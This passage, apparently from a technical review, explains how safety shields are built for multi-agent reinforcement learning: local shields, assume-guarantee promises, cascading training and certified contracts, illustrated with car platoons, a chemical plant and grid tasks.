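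The 2022 tests also put unshielded agents at a disadvantage, because all agents took a random action 5% of the time and only the shielded ones had something to stop that action from causing a crash. The 2024 tests removed this randomness, and the violations of unshielded agents on ISR with fixed starts fell from 12.3 to 4.0. Tripakis and Amato (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shielding*, report thousands of collisions during training without a shield and none with one.

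Melcer and colleagues also tested agents with their shields removed after training. On ISR with fixed starts, agents trained with local shields had 25.8 violations in 100 episodes, and those trained with a central shield had 50.6. Both groups did worse than agents that had never had a shield. They had evidently come to rely on the shield's corrections, even though training had penalised every blocked action.

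### When the agents see different things

If an agent can see its teammate only when the two are close, the agents no longer share a label, and the 2022 method does not apply. The agents may also have different beliefs about which state they are in, and each agent's safe actions depend on the other's beliefs.

Melcer illustrates this with four states. Agent 1's observation fits states A and C, and agent 2 cannot tell A from B or C from D. Agent 1 can rule out B and D, but it still has to consider them because agent 2's list in state A must also be safe in B. That depends on what agent 1 would be allowed to do in B, where its observation might fit yet another state, and so on.

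In their 2024 extension, Melcer and colleagues avoid this chain of reasoning by choosing all the lists together before the agents start. A local shield is now a table that gives agent i a list DSᵢ(o) for each observation o. For every state q and every combination of observations that can occur there, the lists must satisfy

DS₁(o₁) × … × DSₙ(oₙ) ⊆ CS(q),

where CS(q) is the set of joint actions that the central shield allows in q. None of the lists may be empty.

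A simple algorithm chooses one safe rectangle for each state, which gives each agent a list of actions for that state. When an agent sees o, it may take only the actions that are on its list in every state where it could see o. The result is always safe, but it can leave an agent with no allowed action. This can happen in the earlier example with actions a and b, where the agents must match in one state and differ in the other, and agent 2 cannot tell the states apart. Two of the four possible combinations of rectangles leave agent 2 with no allowed action.

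### Leaving the choice to a solver

Melcer and colleagues search these combinations with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical constraints. They first need every largest safe rectangle for each state. To find these rectangles, their algorithm starts with all actions on every agent's list and goes through the unsafe joint actions one by one. Whenever a rectangle contains an unsafe joint action, the algorithm replaces it with several smaller ones, each of which removes a different agent's part of that joint action from that agent's list. At the doorway, it starts with {0, 1} × {0, 1}. Removing the collision (1,1) gives {0} × {0, 1} and {0, 1} × {0}, the two rectangles found earlier.

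The solver works with two kinds of statement, "state q uses rectangle d" and "agent i may take action a when it sees o". The constraints are:

- Every state uses one of its rectangles.
- If state q uses rectangle d, an agent may not take an action that is missing from its list in d, whatever it could be seeing in q.
- Every agent has at least one allowed action for every observation.

In the example with a and b, suppose the solver chooses {a} × {a} for the first state, which bars agent 2 from taking b. Choosing {a} × {b} for the second state would bar agent 2 from taking a as well, which would break the last constraint. The solver must therefore choose {b} × {a} for the second state, so agent 2 always takes a.

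If the solver finds no solution, the designer can let each shield remember a few earlier observations. This solves the momentum task when agents see only positions, because two consecutive positions determine the velocity. The extra memory makes the problem much larger, since the solver then needs a list for every possible sequence of observations.

Safe local shields may still exist when the search fails. A longer memory might help, or some lists might keep the team out of the conflicting states altogether. The algorithm misses these lists because it requires a list to work in every state the central shield could reach.

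### Flashlights in the dark

The main test of the 2024 method was a task called Flashlight. Two agents must swap places on an empty grid and move at every step. They can see only adjacent cells, but each has a flashlight that extends its view to five cells for one step and then has to recharge. Neither the 2022 method nor the simple algorithm could produce shields for this task.

The solver could do this even without memory. With so little information, the lists have to work like a traffic code that keeps the agents apart when they cannot see each other. The table shows the average reward on the 6-by-6 grid with random starts.

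| Recharge time (steps) | Local, no memory | Local, one earlier observation | Local, two earlier observations | Central shield | No shield (violations per 100 episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 83.7 | 82.7 (5.1) |
| 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.5 (5.2) |
| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |

Memory matters more the longer agents go without seeing one another. A shield that remembers another agent's last observed position can still rule out a collision for a step or two after losing sight of it, whereas a shield without memory must immediately fall back on shared traffic rules.

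The longer memory required much more computation. For two agents on 36 cells, the solver needed about 15,000 variables and less than a tenth of a second without memory, but 25.8 million variables and more than four and a half minutes with a memory of two earlier observations.

On the 6-by-6 grid, local shields lost about 10 to 20 points even with the best memory tested. This contradicts Melcer and colleagues' claim that agents with their shields perform about as well as centrally shielded or unshielded agents, or possibly better. On the 10-by-10 grid, the result depended on the recharge time. With a recharge time of two steps, one earlier observation was enough for 57.2 points, compared with 16.9 for the central shield. With four steps, the score fell to −55.1, while the central shield earned 38.9.

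In a second new task, the agents used the four earlier maps but could see each other only within two cells. Both the simple algorithm and the solver succeeded without memory. Agents further apart than that cannot collide in one step, so they don't need to see each other. On ISR with random starts, unshielded agents scored 5.6 points with 113 violations per 100 episodes. Locally shielded agents scored 61.1 with the simple algorithm and 45.0 with the solver, a difference probably due to chance, since neither method tries to find lists that are good for learning. On SUNY, every kind of agent scored exactly −49.0, presumably because none of them ever completed the task, which a shield could not help with.

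### From a written rule to local machines

Even the solver's lists depend only on what an agent has seen recently. If an agent sees nothing, its observations never change, so a shield without memory must always allow the same actions. Two blind robots at the doorway could still take turns if their shields counted time steps. Robot 1 would go at the first step while robot 2 waited, and robot 2 would go at the second. Robot 1's shield could not allow it to wait at the first step, because it might then still be there when robot 2 started.

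Yang and Yoshida built shields of this kind in April 2026. The designer writes a rule for the whole team in a small formal language. Its main elements are:

- Sh.P, which requires the next state to lie in the set Sh and then continues with rule P.
- P₁ ‖g P₂, which applies rule P₁ if the current state is in the set g and P₂ otherwise.
- μX.P, which allows a rule to repeat.

The rule can end in *idle*, which means it has been completed, or in *fail*. One example has two blind agents on a small grid. The rule (Sh₁.Sh₂.Sh₃.idle) ‖g fail describes a three-step route by which both agents reach their targets if they begin in the one starting state in g.

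A program then turns the rule into local shields in three stages:

1. It converts the rule into an automaton that records how far the team has got.
2. It builds a global machine. Each state of this machine combines a position in the automaton with a set of environment states that the team could be in. The machine finds the joint actions that lead to an allowed next state from every one of these environment states, and picks the largest rectangle among them.
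3. It builds a local machine for each agent. This machine keeps a set of all the global machine's states that are compatible with the agent's observations so far, and allows only actions that are on the agent's list in all of them.

The agents no longer have to agree on a single shield state. Each local machine tracks the set of states that its agent cannot rule out, and this set shrinks or grows with each observation.

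The way the designer writes the rule strongly affects which actions a shield allows. The conservative shield mentioned earlier follows the rule μX.S.X, where S contains all collision-free states. Its joint actions must be safe from all of these states, and often the only such action is for every agent to stay put. The permissive shield has a separate branch for each combination of observations, so the actions in each branch have to be safe only from states that fit those observations.

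With three agents, this permissive shield often ran out of options. Yang and Yoshida again let the agents choose at random among their allowed actions:

| Grid | View (cells) | Shield | Runs in which the shield had no safe list | Runs in which all agents reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1 | Conservative | 0% | 1.7% |
| 3 × 3 | 1 | Permissive | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| 4 × 4 | 1 | Conservative | 0% | 0.6% |
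| 4 × 4 | 1 | Permissive | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 4 × 4 | 2 | Conservative | 0% | 0.9% |
| 4 × 4 | 2 | Permissive | 2.2% | 53.3% |

No collisions occurred with either shield in any of these settings, while almost all unshielded runs ended in one. However, the definition of a collision covered two agents in the same cell but not two agents swapping cells.

Yang and Yoshida also trained two agents on a 3-by-3 grid. The shielded agents never collided, and those with the permissive shield reached their targets most often, whether the shield was in place during training or added afterwards. Agents trained with the conservative shield did only slightly better than random choice, because the shield left them so few actions to choose from.

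### Do the computed probabilities amount to a guarantee?

The pipeline also passes the shielded system to PRISM, a model checker that computes probabilities in systems with random behaviour. PRISM calculates the lowest and highest probability of a violation, and of a shield running out of safe actions, over all the ways the agents could choose among their allowed actions.

For the two blind agents, all four numbers were 0.000000. The highest probability of a violation is the one that matters for safety, because if it is zero, no policy that obeys the shields can cause a violation. This guarantee applies to this task, to within the precision of the calculation, and only if the model and the starting state are correct. A lowest probability of zero would show only that some policy avoids violations.

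Yang and Yoshida report these bounds only for the blind agents, and the percentages in their path-finding tests are frequencies from simulated runs. Unlike Melcer and colleagues, they give no general proof that their pipeline always produces safe local shields.

Such a proof is desirable particularly because of how the local machines handle ambiguous observations. If an agent's observations fit both a state where the rule has failed and a state where it still applies, its local machine ignores the first state and uses the list from the second. If the rule has in fact failed, nothing guarantees that this list is safe. A designer can check each finished shield with PRISM, but would have to require a worst-case probability of zero for both shield failures and violations. The permissive shields in the table would not pass, because they ran out of safe actions in some runs.

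### The cost of starting from the whole team

Local shields take little computation to use but a lot to build. For the grid maps, Melcer and colleagues needed about four and a half minutes in total, almost all of it to compute the central shield and less than 30 seconds to split it. Splitting time grows only in proportion to the size of the central shield, but that size and the number of joint actions to check both tend to grow exponentially with the number of agents. All the experiments from 2022 and 2024 used two agents.

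The 2026 pipeline does not need a central shield computed from a safety game, but its global machine can be even larger because it works with sets of states. Two agents on the seven free cells of the 4-by-4 grid have 42 collision-free arrangements, which can form more than 4 trillion sets. Most of these sets probably never arise, but the method does not prevent their number from growing quickly, and the experiments used at most three agents.

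Building an accurate model also takes work. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of theirs with subtle but serious bugs before getting an accurate one. A shield built from any of the earlier versions would have come with the same proof of safety. A model can also be simplified too far. Melcer and colleagues suggest treating all positions in which two agents are at least 10 cells apart as a single state, which makes the model smaller with little downside. If the designer does the same for all positions at least 2 cells apart, the algorithm may find no shield. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a later attempt by the same researchers to learn shields without being given a model or a safety property.

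A central shield cannot be split into local shields if it takes too long to compute, as in the line of three cars that Brorholt and colleagues studied.

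## Promises in a fixed order, 2024

Brorholt and colleagues replace the central shield with a separate one for each agent, computed using only the variables that agent observes. Each shield makes its agent keep a promise, called a local obligation. The agents have a fixed order, and each may rely on the promises of the agents before it. The promises set each agent's responsibilities in advance, so the agents don't have to communicate while they act.

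### Proving a system safe in parts

The method adapts assume-guarantee reasoning, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s and 1980s to verify concurrent programs piece by piece. A component often works correctly only if the components around it do too, so each proof may start from an assumption. The notation

⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩

means that component C guarantees G as long as A holds. For n components, the standard rule requires a chain of such statements:

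⟨true⟩ C₁ ⟨G₁⟩, ⟨G₁⟩ C₂ ⟨G₂⟩, …, ⟨Gₙ₋₁⟩ Cₙ ⟨φ⟩.

The first component must satisfy its guarantee G₁ whatever the others do. The second may assume G₁ while satisfying its own guarantee G₂, and so on, until the last one guarantees φ, the safety property of the whole system. If every statement in the chain holds, the system satisfies φ without any assumptions.

The rule is acyclic, meaning no component relies on a promise that comes later in the chain. Without this restriction, the reasoning can go wrong. Suppose two robots each promise to stay out of a doorway as long as the other does. If both enter at once, neither has broken its promise, but they collide. In a chain, the first promise is unconditional, so the later ones can build on it.

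Program verification checks whether existing components keep their promises. Learning agents have no finished policies to check yet, so Brorholt and colleagues compute a shield for each statement in the chain. Each shield makes its agent keep the promise under the given assumption, whatever policy the agent learns.

### Computing a shield from part of the state

A state consists of several variables, and each agent observes some of them. The projection of a state to agent i keeps only the variables that agent i observes. The designer uses these projections to build a local model for each agent. In this model, observation o′ can follow observation o after action a if that could happen in at least one full state that projects to o, for some choice of actions by the other agents. In the agent's safety game, everything the agent cannot see is part of the opponent.

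The designer must also project the promise, but an ordinary projection is unsafe because it counts an observation as safe if at least one safe state could produce it. In the doorway example, x₁ and x₂ are each 1 if the respective robot is in the doorway and 0 otherwise, so only (1,1) is unsafe. Each robot observes only its own variable. Since (1,0) and (0,1) are safe, each robot's shield lets it enter, and the robots can collide.

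The restricted projection counts an observation as safe only if every state consistent with that observation is safe. Because the full state might be (1,1), neither robot may enter, which is the same standstill the strict test produced. The designer can still give robot 2 the right of way by having robot 1 promise to stay out and robot 2 promise nothing. Together these promises imply the safety property, and projection loses nothing because each promise depends only on what its own robot observes.

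A local shield that enforces the restricted projection also enforces the promise in the full system. Any run of the full system, reduced to what agent i observes, is a run of the local model. If the full run broke the promise, the reduced run would contain an observation that is unsafe under the restricted projection, and the local shield prevents such observations. So if every agent has such a shield and the promises together imply the safety property, the team is safe.

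This first result requires no order or assumptions, but it is often useless in practice. The local model allows unseen agents to do anything, so a local shield may not exist.

### What an agent may assume

The order of the agents weakens that opponent. Let φ₁, …, φₙ be promises that together imply the team's safety property. For each agent i, the main theorem requires the following:

1. Take the full model and remove every transition that the most permissive shield for φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁ would forbid.
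2. Project the remaining model to the variables agent i observes.
3. Find a shield for this local model that enforces the restricted projection of φᵢ.

If all the local shields exist and are compatible, they keep the team safe. Brorholt and colleagues call the combination a distributed shield. Agent 1 comes first in the order, so it cannot rely on promises from any other agent, and no agent relies on promises from agent n, which comes last.

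Shields are compatible if every state has at least one joint action that passes all of them. This is always true when each agent controls only its own action and the environment accepts every combination, because any selection of one allowed action per agent passes all the shields. It can fail when the environment rules out some combinations, as in the example by Melcer and colleagues with two states that look the same.

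The proof goes through the agents in order. Agent 1's shield enforces φ₁ in the full system, by the argument about reduced runs. Suppose that the shields of agents 1 to i − 1 enforce their promises. The designer computed agent i's shield for a system in which the most permissive shield enforces those promises. That shield allows everything that any safe shield allows, so with the earlier agents' actual shields, the real system has the same transitions or fewer. Removing transitions cannot create a new way to break a promise, so agent i's shield still enforces φᵢ. Once the argument reaches agent n, all the promises hold, and so does the safety property.

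Taken literally, the first step would require a shield for all the earlier agents at once, which could be nearly as large as the central shield. The last part of the proof avoids this by allowing a local model to include transitions that the earlier promises exclude, as long as it includes every transition they permit. The designer can therefore write a small local model directly and remove only behaviour that an earlier promise clearly rules out.

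### Why a car can ignore its mirror

Car 1 is at the back of the line of cars, and the environment controls the car at the front. Once a second, each of the other cars chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 metres per second squared. Speeds range from −10 to 20 metres per second, so cars can reverse. Car i observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance dᵢ between them. Its promise is 0 < dᵢ < 200.

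Without assumptions, only car 1 has a local shield, because any other car might be hit from behind. With the fixed order, car 2 may assume that car 1 keeps its promise never to hit car 2. The designer removes such collisions from car 2's local model, which makes a shield possible. Car 3 can then rely on car 2, and so on up the line. Brorholt and colleagues note that human drivers reason in the same way.

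The assumption matters most when a car has to brake, because braking brings it closer to the car behind. Under the assumption, car i can brake as hard as it needs to without observing the car behind it.

### How close a car may follow

Aalborg University's *Safe and Optimal Cruise Control*, a page on an earlier two-car model, gives the rules of motion in more detail. The follower chooses its acceleration first, without knowing what the front car will do. The gap then changes by the average of the relative speeds at the start and end of the one-second step.

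The following calculation uses these rules but comes from neither source. Both cars start at 10 metres per second, and the front car brakes until it is reversing at 10 metres per second. The follower chooses one action for the first second, then also brakes.

| Follower's first action | Gap lost in the first second | Gap lost while both brake (9 s) | Gap lost after the front car reaches −10 m/s | Total |
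|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| Hold speed | 1 m | 18 m | 1 m | 20 m |
| Accelerate | 2 m | 36 m | 4 m | 42 m |

If the follower holds its speed, it is 2 metres per second faster than the front car after one second. Both then brake equally hard, so the gap shrinks by 2 metres every second for nine seconds, until the front car reaches its lowest speed. The follower needs one more second to match it. The gap must stay above zero, so the shield may let the follower brake at any gap, hold its speed only if the gap exceeds 20 metres, and accelerate only if it exceeds 42.

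The upper limit of 200 metres works the other way round. If the front car speeds up to 20 metres per second, a follower that holds its speed for the first second falls back by 10 metres before it catches up in speed, and one that brakes falls back by 22. At 10 metres per second, the shield should therefore allow the following:

| Gap | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 m | brake |
| Above 20 m, up to 42 m | brake, hold |
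| Above 42 m, below 178 m | brake, hold, accelerate |
| From 178 m, below 190 m | hold, accelerate |
| From 190 m, below 200 m | accelerate |

At lower speeds, the front car has less speed to lose, so the follower can drive closer. When both cars are standing still, the follower needs a gap of more than 10 metres to hold its speed and more than 22 to accelerate.

These figures leave out a crash further up the road. If the front car hit the car ahead of it and stopped instantly, a follower travelling at 10 metres per second would need 25 metres to stop. The follower cannot assume that this never happens, because the front car's promise comes later in the order, so a local model that follows the theorem exactly has to include such stops.

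A shield that ignored stops caused by a crash would still be safe if every car had such a shield. No car stops this way before the first crash, so every shield's model is correct until then, and the first crash cannot happen. But this argument relies on all the promises at once, which the acyclic rule does not allow.

### From hours to seconds

The local models are small. If speeds change in steps of 2 metres per second and the model rounds distances to whole metres, one car can observe about 51,000 combinations. The full state of three cars can take about 162 million values, and that of ten cars about 5 × 10³².

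Every car has the same kind of observations and the same promise, so Brorholt and colleagues computed one local shield and copied it to all the cars.

| Task | Central shield | Local shield |
|---|---|---|
| Three cars, gaps below 50 m | 78 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Three cars, gaps below 200 m | stopped after 12 hours, less than 3% complete | 6.5 seconds |
| Ten cars, gaps below 200 m | not attempted | the same 6.5 seconds |

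Computing the central shield for three cars and the full range would have taken more than 400 hours at the pace of the first 12 hours. The comparison covers only computing time. Brorholt and colleagues expect the central shield to allow more actions than the local shields because it can coordinate the cars, but they do not measure how many more.

Copying one shield works because the cars are alike. If every agent had different observations and a different promise, the designer would have to compute a separate shield for each one. The total computation would still grow only in proportion to the number of agents, as long as each agent observes only a few variables.

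### Training one agent at a time

The shields keep the cars apart but do not make them drive well. In Aalborg University's two-car model, a follower under the safe strategy was on average 138 distance units behind the front car after 100 seconds. Training the follower under the same strategy reduced the average distance to 24.

Brorholt and colleagues also use an order for training, which they call cascading learning. It depends on which agents can affect each other. Agent i depends on agent j if a change in agent j's policy can change the probability of anything agent i observes. The algorithm works as follows:

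1. Draw a graph of these dependencies.
2. Pick an agent that depends on no untrained agent, and train it to minimise its own cost. The untrained agents meanwhile choose at random among their allowed actions.
3. Fix the trained agent's policy, treat it as part of the environment, and return to the second step.

If the remaining agents all depend on one another in a cycle, the algorithm has no agent to pick and stops with an error.

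A car observes the speed of the car ahead, so it depends on that car and, through it, on all the cars further ahead. Without shields, it would also depend on the car behind, since a hit from behind would change its speed. Each pair of neighbours would then form a cycle. The shields rule out such hits, so the cars can train one after another from front to back. The promises run in the opposite direction.

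Training in this order removes the non-stationarity that makes learning in teams difficult. When a car starts to train, the cars it depends on have already stopped learning. Brorholt and colleagues prove that each agent's observations follow the same distribution in training as they will when all the finished policies run together.

They also prove that the result is Pareto optimal, meaning that no change of policies can lower one agent's cost without raising another's. This holds if each agent's training reaches the policy with the lowest cost for that agent and there is only one such policy. If any policies change, the first agent in the training order whose policy changed must have a higher cost, because the agents it depends on behave as before and its old policy was the only best response to them.

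Pareto optimality does not guarantee a low total cost. Suppose the first agent can choose between two policies. Under one, its own cost is 100 and the second agent's is 200. Under the other, its own cost is 101 and the second agent's is 150. The first agent chooses the policy with the lower cost for itself, so the total is 300 instead of 251. Both outcomes are Pareto optimal. In the line of cars, a car near the front might copy every change of speed ahead to save a few metres, even if this makes it harder for all the cars behind to follow closely.

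The conditions are also hard to meet in practice. Training that stops after a limited number of episodes usually finds a good policy without proof that it is the best. If two policies are equally good for an agent, it may pick the one that is worse for the other agents.

### Ten cars

The main experiment used ten cars, nine of them controlled by agents. A car's cost was the sum of its distances to the car ahead over 100 seconds. Brorholt and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times and evaluated every policy over 1,000 episodes. They compared cascading learning with agents that chose actions at random under the same shields, and with MAPPO, a widely used deep-learning algorithm for teams, run without shields. The last column shows the cost divided by nine agents and 100 seconds.

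| Method | Shielded | Cost | Average gap, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | yes | 71,871 | 80 m |
| Cascading learning, lowest cost | yes | 26,435 | 29 m |
| MAPPO, lowest cost | no | 16,854 | 19 m |

The best MAPPO run had a cost 36% lower than cascading learning. Brorholt and colleagues inspected it and found that the cars drove very close together, risking a crash. A shielded car travelling at 10 metres per second may hold its speed only if the gap is at least 20 metres, so a gap of 19 metres is too short.

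Driving that close is usually safe because the shield's worst case is very unlikely. The car at the front of the line accelerates, holds its speed or brakes at random, with equal probability at speeds between 0 and 10 metres per second. When it is reversing, it accelerates with probability 1/2 and brakes with probability 1/4. The probability that it brakes ten times in a row, from 10 metres per second to −10, is therefore (1/3)⁶ × (1/4)⁴, or about 1 in 187,000. The shield allows for this at every step, just as the shield for icy roads treated a rare slide like a common one.

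MAPPO was also unreliable. Brorholt and colleagues added a penalty of 1,600 for each step in an unsafe state, having started at 100 and doubled the value until safety got worse again. Many runs still had costs above 100,000 at the end of training, mainly because of these penalties, and a considerable share of episodes remained unsafe. Cascading learning reached similar policies in every run and needed far less training.

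The experiment does not show how much of this difference comes from the shields. Cascading learning had shields, trained the agents in order and used a learning algorithm that gradually divides the state space into finer parts. MAPPO had none of these and ran with default settings. The shields work with any policy, so MAPPO could have been run with the same local shields to separate their effect from the others. That run would also have shown whether the higher cost of 26,435 came from enforcing safety or from training each car only for its own benefit.

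### A chemical plant

In the line of cars, each agent follows one other agent, and all the shields are alike. The second study has a more complicated network of ten production units, each with a 50-litre tank. Units pass material to others further down, and the last two, units 9 and 10, supply two consumers whose demand changes over time. Every half second, each unit opens or closes its three inlets. Material from other units is free, while outside suppliers charge a price that rises and falls. A unit observes only its own tank and a shared clock, and it cannot stop material from flowing out.

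No tank may overflow, and units 9 and 10 may not run dry. Unit 9 cannot guarantee on its own that it won't run dry, because its only outside supplier may deliver as little as 2.15 litres a second, while its consumer can draw up to 3.15 litres a second through each of two connections. In the worst case, a full tank would be empty after about 12 seconds.

Brorholt and colleagues therefore extended the promise to every unit, so that no tank overflows or runs dry. The original requirement did not include this for units 1 to 8, but the units further down need it. Units 1 to 3 keep the promise without relying on other units, units 4 and 5 rely on units 1 to 3, and so on down to the consumers. Two types of shield were enough, one for units with a single outflow and one for units with two, and computing both took less than a second.

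Training went in the opposite order, from unit 10 to unit 1. Unit 10 can always draw from the units above, whatever policies they learn, because they never run dry. But those units depend on unit 10, because its policy determines how much it draws from them.

The lowest cost with cascading learning was 172, compared with 292 for a single shielded policy for the whole plant and 291 for unshielded MAPPO. Here the shielded agents had a lower cost than the unshielded ones, so shields do not always raise a team's cost. But as before, the methods differ in more than the shields, which weakens the comparison.

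The plant also shows where selfish training could waste money. Unit 10 gets material for free, even if taking it forces a unit further up to buy more while prices are high. The cost that unit 10 learns to minimise does not include that purchase.

### Finding the promises

The designer has to write the promises by hand. Brorholt and colleagues call this an art, but found that natural choices often exist. The promises for the cars were parts of the safety property, while for the plant someone had to notice that the upper units must not run dry.

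A poor choice of promise does not make the team unsafe. If a promise is too strong for an agent to keep, or too weak for a later agent to rely on, the computation finds no shield for that agent. The designer then has to work out which promise to change, and a large team may have many candidates. The designer must also choose the order, and ten agents can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. In both studies, the order followed from the layout.

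In program verification, algorithms can learn suitable assumptions by testing them against the finished components. Learning promises for shields is harder, because neither the promises nor the agents' behaviour is known yet. Brorholt and colleagues suggest trial and error, for example with a genetic algorithm, which would repeatedly vary the promises and keep the ones that work best.

### Teams without a first agent

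Some teams have no suitable order. If the line of cars closes into a ring on a circular road, every car has another behind it that might hit it, so none can keep its promise without relying on another car. No car can therefore come first in the order, even though the ring is no more dangerous than the line. Adalat and colleagues later removed the fixed order by certifying mutual promises together, but their version of the platoon has only three cars, a top speed of 2 and gaps below 20.

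Cycles are even more common in training. Two robots that see each other in an open hall depend on each other, because each one's movements affect what the other observes. Local shields may still exist for them, but cascading learning does not apply. They would have to learn at the same time, without the guarantee that the conditions they train in match those they meet later.

### From a grid to real distances

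Both studies used discretised states, so distances, speeds and tank levels could take only a limited number of values, whereas real distances vary continuously. If a model rounds a gap of 20.4 metres up to 21, its shield may allow an action that is unsafe at the real distance. The designer must therefore treat each rounded state as the worst real state it could represent. Finer steps reduce the loss from this caution but make each local model larger.

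Brorholt and colleagues left continuous systems to future work. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents an Aalborg tool that computes shields for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches, and compresses the shields enough to run on small embedded devices. The tool does not yet sample random dynamics systematically, so its model could miss a rare outcome. The chemical plant has random dynamics because the flow through each pipe can be anywhere between 2.15 and 3.15 litres a second.

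## Mutual promises certified together, 2026

Cars on a circular road cannot make their promises in order, because no car comes first. In June 2026, Adalat and colleagues removed the need for an order. Their method lets each agent rely on the promises of all the others, and checks all the promises together before training begins. The promises form a contract, a tuple of local obligations, one for each agent, that together imply the team's safety property.

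### When mutual promises prove nothing

Two robots that each promise to stay out of a doorway as long as the other does can still collide there. Their promises have the form "if A, then B" and "if B, then A", which are both true when A and B are false, so they prove neither A nor B. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) notes that the simplest assume-guarantee rule for two components does not support circular reasoning.

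The mistake is easy to make in practice. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (Alberdingk Thijm, Beckett and colleagues, 2023) studies networks of routers, each of which picks the best route its neighbours offer. Such a network can be too large to verify at once. An engineer can instead describe the routes each router should end up with, then check each router separately, assuming its neighbours match their descriptions. The paper shows that this check can accept false descriptions.

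Suppose router V receives a route with a preference of 100 from outside and exchanges routes with router D, which gets routes only from V. The engineer wrongly writes that both will hold a route with a preference of 200. V passes the check because it would choose such a route if D offered it. D passes because it takes whatever V offers. But no router ever created this route, and both end up with the route with a preference of 100.

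To fix this, the descriptions must state what each router holds at each step. The check then covers the starting state, and tests every later step against what the neighbours held one step earlier. V and D start without any route, so the false description fails immediately. A description in which they acquire the route at step 5 also fails, because V could get it then only if D had it at step 4, and D only if V did.

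Safety promises can support each other in the same way. All of them must hold at the start, and whenever all have held so far, no allowed action may break any of them at the next step. On the circular road, suppose no car has hit another and every gap is long enough for the car behind to brake. If each car picks an action that keeps its own gap long enough, both conditions will still hold one second later, and every second after that. Each car relies on the others, but no car's promise has to be established before the rest.

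### From promises to lists of actions

Adalat and colleagues write the obligations in a part of linear temporal logic that can express only safety properties. It includes "next" and a weak form of "until", written p W q, which means that p holds until q does, or forever if q never does. A robot can therefore promise to wait until another has passed, but not to pass eventually itself. Each agent's obligation may mention only facts from that agent's fixed vocabulary.

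As in the single-agent case, the method converts each obligation into an automaton with a bad state for violations, then takes the product of these automata and the environment model. Each state of the product has the form (s, q₁, …, qₙ), where s is the environment's state and qᵢ is the state of agent i's automaton.

The next step resembles the safety game for one agent. W₀ contains every product state, and then, round by round,

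Wₖ₊₁ = the states where no automaton is in a bad state and some action rectangle R has all its possible outcomes in Wₖ.

"All its possible outcomes" covers every joint action in R and every random result of each. The process stops when a round removes nothing. The remaining states form the greatest fixed point of the rule, the largest set that the rule leaves unchanged. Adalat and colleagues call this set the rectangular winning region.

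A contract is certified if it passes two tests:

- The obligations together imply the safety property.
- The initial state lies in the rectangular winning region.

The first test fails if the promises are too weak, and the second if the team cannot keep them. For each state in the region, the method then picks one safe rectangle, which gives each agent its own list of actions. If there are several safe rectangles, it picks the one whose lists contain the most actions in total. It breaks ties by the number of joint actions, then by a fixed ordering.

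The rectangular winning region is the same set of states that a central shield for these promises would have. Under a central shield, a state survives a round exactly when at least one joint action keeps the team inside. The same rule applies here, because a single joint action is already a rectangle with one action on each list. The rectangles restrict only the choice of actions within those states.

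The check is therefore also a single proof about the whole team, and the method divides its result into separate lists. Unlike the ordered method, the check never examines one agent's promise under assumptions about the others.

### Getting the missing action back

At the doorway, where only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe, the strict test allowed each agent only action 0, which ruled out the rewarding joint action (1,0). Adalat and colleagues restore it by obliging agent 2 to always play 0, with no obligation on agent 1.

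This contract passes the first test because (1,1) cannot happen if agent 2 never plays 1. In the second test, agent 2's automaton enters its bad state as soon as agent 2 plays 1, so no safe rectangle can have 1 on agent 2's list. The remaining rectangles are {0} × {0}, {1} × {0} and {0, 1} × {0}. The method picks the largest, which contains (1,0).

Without the extra promise, the safety property would leave two equally large rectangles, one for each robot's right of way, and the fixed ordering would determine which one is used, regardless of reward. The promise makes the right choice explicit.

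But the example shows an improvement only over the strict test, because the 2022 algorithm of Melcer and colleagues reaches the same rectangle if it starts from (1,0). The contract method adds promises that can depend on past events, and a way to choose among contracts by the reward they bring.

### Why the team stays safe

If a contract is certified and every agent always picks an action from its list, the team never violates the safety property. The proof of this safety theorem is by induction over time steps.

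The second test establishes that the team starts in the winning region. Suppose the team is still there at step t. Each agent picks an action from its own list, so the joint action lies in the chosen rectangle. Every possible outcome of a joint action in that rectangle is in the region, so the team is still there at step t + 1. No state in the region has an automaton in a bad state, so every agent keeps its obligation forever. The first test establishes that the obligations together imply the safety property.

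The proof assumes that the agents act in shared time steps and that each agent knows its current list. It doesn't depend on how well the agents have learned, and they don't have to communicate during an episode.

### Holding doors open for a runner

The Pressure Plate task takes place on a 7-by-4 grid with two doors. Each door is open only while its holder, one of two agents, stands on the matching plate. A third agent, the runner, has to get through the doors to a goal. The safety property is that the runner can always get back:

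G((¬Z ∧ (Iₖ ∨ Aₖ)) → Bₖ), for both doors k.

Z means the team has reached the goal, Iₖ that the runner is in door k, Aₖ that the runner is beyond door k, and Bₖ that the runner has an open route back to the near side. If a holder steps off its plate while the runner is beyond the door, the door closes and the property fails.

The runner cannot prevent this, so Adalat and colleagues gave the ordinary shielded agents a rule that keeps the runner out of both doors. The rule is safe, but a runner that follows it cannot get through.

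The certified contract obliges each holder never to leave its plate before the team reaches the goal, and obliges the runner to satisfy the full safety property. Suppose holder 1 stands on its plate and the runner waits in front of the open door. If holder 1 stepped off, its automaton would enter a bad state, so its list contains only actions that keep it in place, such as doing nothing. Because holder 1 can't leave, the runner can enter and still have a way back, so "enter" can go on the runner's list. The environment carries out the agents' moves in a random order at each step, but the holder stays on its plate whatever the order.

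The contract does not require a holder to go to its plate, and all three agents could stand still forever without breaking a promise. The reward has to prevent that, and the task rewards the holders for approaching their plates and the runner for approaching the goal.

This contract does not need mutual reliance either. Each holder can keep its promise whatever the others do, and only the runner relies on anyone else. The ordered method of Brorholt and colleagues should therefore be able to use the same promises, with the runner last. The doorway contract also has an obvious order, since agent 2 can keep its promise alone. Both worked examples show what promises can achieve, but not why the promises should be circular.

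### Choosing a contract during training

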